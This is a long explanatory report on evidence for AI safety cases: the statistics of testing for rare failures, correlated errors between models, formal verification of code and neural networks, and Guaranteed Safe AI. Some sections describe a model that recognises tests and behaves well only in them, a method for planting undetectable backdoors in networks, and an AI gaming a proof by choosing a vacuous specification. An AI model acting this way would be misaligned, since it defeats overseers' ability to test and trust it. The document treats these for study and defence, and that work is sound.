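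AI companies have since published filled-in safety cases for some of their own models. Feakins and colleagues object to relying on tests at release. They also argue that AI developers cannot justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries without adopting those industries' methods, especially finding and reducing hazards from the start of design.

One proposed alternative addresses the danger that a model helps someone build a weapon. The developers would record that the training text contains relevant knowledge and that they cannot remove all of it. They would then train the model to refuse harmful requests, note that this works imperfectly, add further safeguards, and have a named person accept the remaining risk.

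AI developers can reasonably reply that no design theory yet links training choices to behaviour. Developers who remove text about weapons have to test the finished model to learn what it still knows. Even with SMIRK's small network, the team found by experiment that the network needed pictures of cylinders in training to tell people from simple shapes. Feakins and colleagues themselves cite an open question from Hilton and colleagues (2025), who also work on frontier safety cases, about how far current training encourages models to deceive.

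The reply explains why safety cases rely so heavily on tests after training, but developers should still record their earlier decisions. Testers can use a record of what went into the training data to decide where to look and to rule out some faults. For now, though, evidence from development can only support a frontier safety case, whereas design calculations can be the main basis of the case for an engine.

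### Whether safety cases help

There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, even in industries that have used them for decades. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, acknowledge that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible rather than because studies have shown that they work. Such studies would be difficult because major accidents are rare. Industries also often introduced safety cases alongside other reforms after a disaster, so a later fall in accidents could have several causes.

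The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will distort their thinking, and would rather they collected evidence about its risks. This concern resembles the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case. Feakins and colleagues read Greenblatt's criticism as support for their own view.

Clymer's paper suggests that reviewers read the safety case alongside a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace the safety case, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless favour counter-cases, which serve much the same purpose, and want people independent of the authors to challenge the argument. That could correct for the authors' wishful thinking, provided the challengers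 have access to the system as well as the document, and the decision-maker is free to refuse approval.

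## What statistics says about testing for very rare failures

A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this still leaves about a one in ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Checking that software is this reliable by running it and counting the failures would take far too long.

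### How long a clean test has to be

Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant average rate of *r* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, a tester needs a test so long that a program with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/r

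To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 hours, a program must run for 3,000 hours, or about four months, without failing. For a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours, it must run for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. If the program fails once during the test and the tester doesn't change it, the required time rises from 3/r to about 4.7/r hours, where r is the claimed maximum failure rate per hour.

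The rule also applies to systems that act only when called on. To claim that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in a million conversations, a company needs three million conversations with no dangerous advice, and a reliable way to judge them.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

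Faster testing can help with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Flight-control software takes in new data ten or more times a second, so it must handle a very large number of inputs correctly. If a system received only one input a day and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure would fall to 1.3 years. They warn that slower systems usually need more computing time for each input, and that someone has to check each answer. Checking is an even bigger obstacle with language models, because an expert may need hours to judge one long answer.

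Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves reliability less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

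British nuclear guidelines of the time accepted this limit. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a safety case could never assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/r rule, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support a claim of that rate, and a plant that needed a lower rate would need other protection. Civil aviation set no failure rate for software and relied on controlling how it was developed. IEC 61508, the industrial standard, recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, accepts that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

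### What a clean record says about the future

The 3/r rule does not give the chance that a program will keep working. A Bayesian calculation does, but it needs a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test. Littlewood and Strigini start with a flat prior, which treats every failure rate λ as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, high rates have become less plausible, and the probability density for λ is t·e^(−λt). A program with rate λ survives a further *s* hours with probability e^(−λs). Averaging over all possible rates gives:

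chance of surviving *s* more hours = ∫ t·e^(−λt)·e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how well a program was built. They therefore asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to give a program a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after it passed a test of only 1,000 hours. In one of their solutions, the person already put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

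### Where stronger prior belief can come from

A good record with similar products is one possible source of evidence that a new product will be reliable. If a development method has met its reliability target in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses the target. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

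Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, mention other sources of evidence, including successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development team. Such evidence rarely justifies a complete prior, but it may support one limited statement. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that a failure probability is below 0.001. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the statements the assessor can justify and fills in the rest of the prior to give the most pessimistic forecast.

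For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that a small program has no faults, and be unable to say how often it would fail if it had any. The program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. A very high failure rate would probably have shown up already, and a very low one would cause little trouble soon. The worst case lies in between, at about one failure in 1,400 hours. A program with that rate has a 49% chance of surviving the first 1,000 hours and a 51% chance of failing in the next 1,000, so:

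chance of failure in the next 1,000 hours = (0.1 × 0.49 × 0.51) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49) ≈ 2.6%

With the flat prior it was 50%. The chance of failure never exceeds 10%, the assessor's initial doubt, however far ahead the assessor looks. A single failure would invalidate the argument, since it would prove that the program has a fault. Salako and Muhammad explain that the guaranteed chance of future success then drops to zero, unless the assessor can also justify a limit on how badly a faulty program would behave.

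An unjustified prior can greatly reduce the amount of testing an assessor appears to need. With a flat prior on the probability of failure per demand, 4,602 clean demands are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. If the assessor keeps only a few broad statements from that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. Most of the apparent reduction came from details of the prior that nobody had evidence for.

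*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, which applies these methods to driverless cars. The operator starts with limited use and expands it as the hours without failure accumulate. In the example above, the chance of failure during each doubling of the total hours would be at most 2.6%, judged at the start of that doubling. The same paper reports work on carrying evidence from one version of the software to the next, which requires good reason to believe that the change was an improvement.

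Nobody can reasonably start with 90% confidence that a frontier model has no faults, because every such model makes mistakes. An assessor could make a narrower claim, such as that a model has no tendency to sabotage its operator's code, but would still need a reason for the prior. Knowing how training produces such tendencies could provide that reason. Without that knowledge, the prior is largely a guess, and a short test does little to correct it.

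### Why backups help pumps more than programs

Redundancy lets engineers claim very low failure rates for hardware after fairly short tests. About 3,000 starts without a failure can support a claim that a pump fails to start less than once in 1,000 attempts. If two such pumps fail independently, both fail less than once in a million attempts.

Butler and Finelli apply the same reasoning to three programs, written by separate teams, that run once a second and vote on each result. If each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of a wrong majority could be as high as about 1% per hour.

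Testing whether two programs fail independently takes as long as testing the whole system. If each program failed once in 100,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher, a test lasting a hundred years would probably not reveal a joint failure.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used less reliable programs, which fail often enough to measure. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same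 million inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that this would have happened on 127 inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry, not the specification. They had rewritten the specification after another institute's experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They cautioned that their result came from one small problem and did not show that multiple versions are useless.

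Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their authors never share a misconception, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million, but in this case both fail on one in 10,000.

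### Shared errors among AI models

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 were expected. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent did not reliably change the mistakes. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs had some failures, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

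Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

Language models that judge text also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicted fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

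9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

By this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would count as only about 2.6 votes. The items were deliberately varied in difficulty, and people disagree on many of them, so judges might share fewer errors on clearer questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar pattern in mathematics, where answers are less open to dispute. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so checking models two at a time would have underestimated how often they all fail. The 5.2% is a rough estimate, and a few mistakes in the answer key would inflate it, because every model would appear wrong on those problems.

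Companies often use one model to check another. Choosing the checker from a different family can make the two models' errors less correlated without much reducing how often both accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) includes a set of tests that read models' judgements from their internal activity. In those tests, using different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, joint acceptance rose slightly.

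Their formula explains why the gain is small. If both models accept a share *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability:

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

With *p* at 25%, cutting ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the result from 13% to 11%, while halving *p* and leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 5.5%. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than a less similar one. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so improving accuracy may also raise ρ.

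### When tests differ from real use

All these estimates are valid only if the tests match the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use. Suppose the program that monitors a lift doorway misses a dog's lead one time in ten and makes no other mistakes. In an office block, a lead might lie across the doorway once in 100,000 closings, so the program fails once in a million closings. In a block of flats where leads are a hundred times as common, it fails once in 10,000. A failure rate correctly estimated in the office block would therefore be too low for the flats. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

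The tests also have to be largely independent. A tester learns little more from a thousand slight rewordings of one question than from the original. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which even small departures from independence significantly changed the conclusions.

Hostile users create a further difficulty because they do not choose inputs at random. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may be so unusual that random testing would never produce it, but once someone finds it, thousands of people can use it the same day.

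A crane beam responds to a test load exactly as it does to the same load in service. A language model may not, because its input can contain clues that it is in a test. Researchers have begun to measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, in frontier models. Its effect on the statistics is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and testers run 300 independent tests without seeing it. If a faulty model would pass all 300 with probability *q*, Bayes' rule gives:

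chance of a fault after the tests = 0.01*q* / (0.01*q* + 0.99)

| How often the fault shows in tests | Chance that a faulty model passes all 300 | Chance of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 test in 100 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 1 test in 1,000 | 74% | 0.74% |
| Never | 100% | 1% |

The middle row could describe a model that shows the fault in 1% of real use but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. About 3,000 clean tests would then lower the chance of a fault to 0.05%. In the bottom row, no number of tests changes that chance, because a faulty model and a sound one give the same results.

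Testers usually don't know which row applies. If they think the two extremes are equally likely, each accounts for half of the original 1% chance of a fault. Tests that find no failures can eliminate the half due to faults that testing would reveal, but the chance of a fault never falls below about 0.5%.

Testers can make tests harder to recognise, for instance by replaying requests from real users. To rely on the results, they must also show that the model could not distinguish the tests from real use, and the absence of failures in the tests is no evidence of that.

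## What formal verification can prove about code and neural networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a program against its specification, and it can cover far more inputs than anyone could test. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a few lines of algebra may be enough to prove how it behaves on all of them.

### What a proof rests on

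Suppose a lift has two load sensors, and its controller averages their readings *a* and *b*:

average = (*a* + *b*) / 2, rounded down to a whole number

The specification requires the result to lie between the two readings. For every pair of readings *a* and *b*, with *a* no larger than *b*, the proof starts from 2*a* ≤ *a* + *b* ≤ 2*b*. Halving gives *a* ≤ average ≤ *b*. Rounding the average down cannot take it below *a*, because *a* is a whole number.

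The program can still break the rule on a real chip. A chip that stores numbers in eight bits cannot hold anything above 255, and typically starts again from 0. Readings of 100 and 200 add up to 300, which the chip stores as 44, so the controller reports an average of 22. The algebra was correct for ordinary numbers, which have no upper limit, so proving something about the lift also requires a model of the machine, an exact description of how the chip stores and adds numbers.

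The specification can also be too weak. A program that always returned the smaller reading would satisfy it but might let an overloaded lift start.

Finally, the proof itself may contain a mistake. For long proofs, engineers write every step in a formal language and run a proof checker, a program that tests each step against a short list of logical rules. The core of a good checker is small enough for experts to examine closely, so they need to trust only that core, however long the proof is.

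### The seL4 kernel

The best-known success of formal verification is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, seL4's developers in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof that its C code always follows its specification. This means, among other things, that the kernel never crashes if the proof's assumptions hold.

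According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the seL4 kernel, it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof, written by hand, covered 7,500 of the lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line covered. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, including much new research and tool-building.

*seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) lists the parts its proof assumes are correct: the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine. The compiler, which translates C into instructions for the chip, was a serious gap because a mistake in it could make a correct program behave incorrectly. The team later closed that gap with a proof, described in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, that the translated code does what the C code means. The paper also describes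 a proof that the kernel enforces its rules on which program may access what. The blog microkerneldude points out that the translation proof also deals with a subtler danger, that the people who wrote the compiler and those who wrote the kernel understood the rules of C differently. The proofs still assume that the chip works as described.

In a safety case, seL4's proofs could support the claim that a fault in a lift's music player cannot overwrite the brake controller's memory, but they are no evidence that the brake controller itself is correct.

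### Bugs at the edge of the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three verified systems that coordinate work across several computers. They found 16 by reading code and running tests. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave wrong results.

The team also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Faria (2017) pointed this out on a mailing list for safety engineers, quoting the study's finding that the bugs were where verified parts met other components. They were in the specifications, in the thin layer of code connecting the system to the outside world, and in supporting tools.

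According to the MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a specification may guarantee too little or too much. The notes mention the rule that a system should carry out each request at most once. If the specification omits this rule, a fully verified bank server may transfer £200 when a customer asks for a £100 transfer, gets no reply and asks again.

These results support using proofs as evidence, since the parts with proofs held up under a determined search for bugs. They also suggest that testing of a verified system should focus on its assumptions and its connections to unverified code.

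### A neural network small enough to check by hand

Since a neural network is a formula, mathematicians can prove things about it too. Most of the formula is multiplication and addition. Between those steps the network applies a simple bend, often the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A very small network might compute:

*y* = ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(*x*), for *x* between 0 and 1

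Neither ReLU receives a negative number here, so *y* = (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1 for every input. Suppose an engineer wants a computer to prove the weaker claim that *y* is at most 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The first ReLU outputs a value from 1 to 2, and the second a value from 0 to 1. Subtracting the largest second value from the smallest first value gives 0, and subtracting the smallest second value from the largest first value gives 2, so *y* must lie between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the method doesn't account for both terms depending on the same *x*. It allows *x* to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second.

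Splitting the input range at 0.5 repairs this:

- For *x* from 0 to 0.5, the first term lies between 1 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so *y* is between 0.5 and 1.5.
- For *x* from 0.5 to 1, the first term lies between 1.5 and 2 and the second between 0.5 and 1, so *y* is again between 0.5 and 1.5.

The two halves cover every input, so this proves that *y* never exceeds 1.5. With pieces of width *h*, the method proves that *y* is at most 1 + *h*, so proving a tighter limit of 1.1 takes ten pieces.

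The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input must be split into ten pieces, a network with five inputs needs 10⁵ combinations, and one that reads a 28-by-28-pixel image needs 10⁷⁸⁴. A verifier can instead split on whether each ReLU receives a positive or a negative number, which makes the rest of the formula simple. This gives up to 2ⁿ cases for *n* ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300.

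### Reluplex and the limit on speed

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so this difficulty is not just a weakness of one method. A counterexample, an input that breaks the rule, is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one, or rules one out, in reasonable time. The proof shows how to turn any logic puzzle of a standard kind into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that verified every network quickly would therefore solve all those puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

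NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many useful networks are easier to verify. Reluplex searches for a counterexample while temporarily allowing some ReLU equations to be violated, then repairs them one by one. It splits on a ReLU only after five failed repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often left the rest with only one possible state each.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests a verification program, Reluplex, on 45 prototype networks that advise a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Together they take up less than 3 MB and could replace a table of over 2 GB. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a bad input between the ones they tried. Reluplex proved for 42 networks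 that, in a defined set of situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, the network never reports that the way is clear. The 42 proofs took about eight hours in total. A different property took 110 hours to prove on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

### How far verifiers have come

Newer tools track how each value depends on the original input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes CROWN, a leading method that bounds a network's output above and below by linear formulas in the input. In the small example, CROWN would keep *x* + 1 and *x* as formulas, subtract them and get exactly 1 without any splitting.

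The bounds become loose when a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. If the input *z* lies between −1 and 1, the closest straight line that stays above the ReLU's output is (*z* + 1)/2. At *z* = 0, this line gives 0.5, but the ReLU outputs 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the tool splits the hard cases into pieces and recomputes the bounds, handling thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

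Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. A tool must either prove a stated property of a network or produce a counterexample before time runs out. In the main part of the 2026 contest, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases. Five of the 24 groups of cases show the range of its results:

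| Task | Weights in the largest network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filtering sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying pictures with small transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

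Reluplex took days on the drone networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases, with a limit of under two minutes per case.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The photograph classifier is the largest in the contest, yet the winner proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are far smaller, but they combine numbers in more complicated ways. They are also the closest to language models, which use the same basic design. The largest language models with public weights have about a trillion of them, about 7,000 times as many as the photograph classifier and 13 million times as many as the transformers.

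Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. The contest was poorly suited to testing that result because its designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declared every case safe would go unnoticed. Most of these tools do not yet produce proofs that a separate checker could verify, though the organisers want to require this eventually.

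A proof about a neural network also depends on how the verifier models the machine. Many verifiers model the network using exact arithmetic, but the chip that runs it rounds numbers. The proof may therefore not hold for the running network when a case is very close to the limit.

### Language models

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every prompt. It can avoid this only if someone describes the set of prompts with a compact rule that a proof can use.

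Verifiers that use the weights do better, but only on parts of a model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) checked how closely the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret a language model's layers match those layers when someone rewords the input. They checked each model, including GPT-2, a small model from 2019, one layer at a time because the tools did not yet scale to a full model.

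*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) has a more modest aim, which is to bound the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A model gives each possible answer a known probability, so researchers can add up the probabilities of the answers they have found. If the harmful answers total 2% and the harmless ones 90%, the true chance of harm is between 2% and 10%. A safety case needs the upper bound, because the lower one shows only that the model is at least that dangerous. Both bounds apply only to that prompt, and only if the researchers judged each answer correctly.

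### Finding something to prove

Most work on verifying networks concerns robustness, because it is easy to write down. For a picture *x* that the network classifies correctly, the property is:

for every picture *x′* in which each pixel differs from *x* by at most ε, the network gives *x′* the same label as *x*

A typical value of ε is 1/255, one step of brightness on an ordinary screen. The property rules out attacks in which many tiny changes to a doorway picture add up to a wrong answer. It does not prove that the network will label a new picture correctly, because, as with SMIRK's pedestrians, nobody has a formula for the right answer.

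Even a simple property can be the wrong one to verify. Katz and colleagues wrote one for the drone networks requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 networks, but their behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

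Even defining a small change is hard with language. One task in the 2026 contest concerns small networks that filter sentences, such as medical questions to a chatbot. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, used a larger language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier had to prove that the filter gives the same answer for every point in the box. Some points match no real sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless in practice. The box may also leave out rewordings that nobody thought of, and the proof does not cover the larger model that produced the numbers.

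There is no accepted formula for "does not help cause a catastrophe". The same instructions for growing bacteria can serve a teaching laboratory or a weapons programme, so the text alone does not settle whether an answer is harmful. A list of banned words would block useful answers to a teacher and miss harmful answers that avoid those words. Developers could train a second network to recognise harmful answers, and prove that the first never produces an answer the second rejects. That proof would rule out only the harmful answers that the second network recognises, and nobody has verified that network against a definition of harm.

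### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend formal guarantees to an AI system's effects on the world. The approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

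The laundry boiler can illustrate the idea. Suppose an AI system controls the burner.

- World model: with the burner on, pressure rises by at most 0.3 bar a minute. With it off, pressure does not rise.
- Specification: pressure never exceeds 10 bar.
- Guard: a simple program checks the pressure every minute and switches the burner off at 9.5 bar or above.

If the pressure is below 9.5 bar at one check, it is below 9.8 at the next, when the program switches the burner off. The pressure therefore stays under 10 bar whatever the AI system does.

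Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful systems. They note that OpenAI's team examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory helped cut the rate to less than 0.4% a decade. The comparison supports their case for theory, but bridge engineers developed theirs for steel and known loads rather than learned software.

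Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to a model of the world. For software, the model can closely match reality because engineers design chips to behave as described. Living things and societies have no such description. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would take a far better model of the human body than biologists have. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of its starting conditions, and someone would have to keep checking that the real equipment still matched it. For example, if scale blocks the pipe to the boiler's pressure gauge, the boiler may burst even though the proof about the burner remains valid.

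Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in 2025 that a world model need not be exact if it errs on the side of caution, and that the approach suits well-defined tasks better than a single proof about everything. The boiler model errs on the side of caution by treating 0.3 bar a minute as the maximum rise in pressure. But caution can make a system less useful. If nobody could rule out a rise of 2 bar a minute, the program would have to switch the burner off at 8 bar, and the laundry might lose the pressure it needs. Under a model that included every way of causing harm, an AI system that writes to millions of people would probably not be allowed to write anything.

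The disagreement is partly about scope. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are both hard to define formally, and suggest combining several specifications or learning them. Dickson's objection is strongest against guarantees about biology or persuasion, and weaker for power grids or aircraft, which engineers can already model well. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop methods for providing such guarantees. As of 2026, verifiers cannot handle a whole language model, so a guarantee about a system that contains one has to come mostly from guards like the one on the boiler.

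### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A verifier might run out of time on a network with an accidental fault. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who hides a fault on purpose can make the search far harder. They imagine a bank that pays a contractor to train a network to judge loan applications. The contractor plants a backdoor, a secret way of changing any application slightly so that the network approves it.

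The first backdoor in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works for any kind of network and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A contractor building a network to assess loan applications could add a part that checks for a valid signature in details that hardly matter, such as the pennies in each amount, and approves the loan if it finds one. If one pattern in 2¹²⁸ is valid, a tester who tried a billion patterns a second for the age of the universe would have about a one in a trillion chance of finding one. Under the standard assumption that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, testing alone won't reveal the backdoor, but someone who studies the weights might notice the extra part.

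The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It covers a narrower class of networks, those with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. Training adjusts only the last set of weights. In one version, the hidden units compute cosines. The contractor draws the random weights so that they look ordinary but follow a secret pattern in one direction. Adding a small secret change to the input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + 180°) = −cos θ, the output changes sign and a refusal becomes an approval.

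An inspector could tell these weights from honestly trained ones only by solving a problem about grids of points in many dimensions that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption about how hard it is to find hidden patterns in data.

The second result does not cover frontier models, which have many layers and adjust almost all their weights in training. It also concerns skillfully hidden faults, and accidental ones may be much easier to find. An exhaustive verifier could in principle find either backdoor, but it might take impossibly long. The theorem does rule out the general argument that a network must be free of backdoors because competent inspectors studied its weights and found none. The bank would do better to control the training, for instance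 by choosing the random numbers itself, because the second construction requires the attacker to choose them.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal proof used to take too much work for most software. At the rate of the seL4 proof, verifying a 100,000-line program would take more than 300 person-years. AI has changed this because language models can write proofs, and a proof checker makes it safe to accept them without trusting the model. The checker rejects faulty proofs, so the model can keep trying until it produces a correct one.

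In September 2025 the company Math Inc. reported that its AI agent Gauss had taken three weeks to complete a machine-checked proof of the strong prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians led by Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich had finished part of the same task in about 18 months. Experts gave Gauss an outline. By late 2026 AI systems were writing long machine-checked proofs with much less guidance.

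AI can also build the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,108 cases, 56 fewer than the winner, and was one of the few tools that gave no wrong answers. This is a good test record, but nobody has proved that Vibecheck itself is correct.

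If proofs become easier to produce, engineers could in practice verify much more of the ordinary software around an AI system, such as the code that controls which files it can open. Easier proofs would not make an NP-complete problem easy in the worst case or define harm formally. A person still has to read the specification and decide whether it expresses what they want. That may become harder, because an AI system pushed to produce a proof may choose a specification that is easy to satisfy. For example, if it adds the contradictory assumption that the lift's first reading is both above and below the second, it can prove anything about the average, and the checker will accept every step.

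## Experiments that plant faults in models and try to find them

Engineers can test how well an ultrasonic probe finds cracks by cutting cracks of known size into spare pieces of steel and giving the pieces to inspectors who don't know where the cracks are. The 90% detection rate in the crane example would come from a trial like this. Without one, a clean inspection report might mean that the beam is free of cracks or that the inspection was poor.

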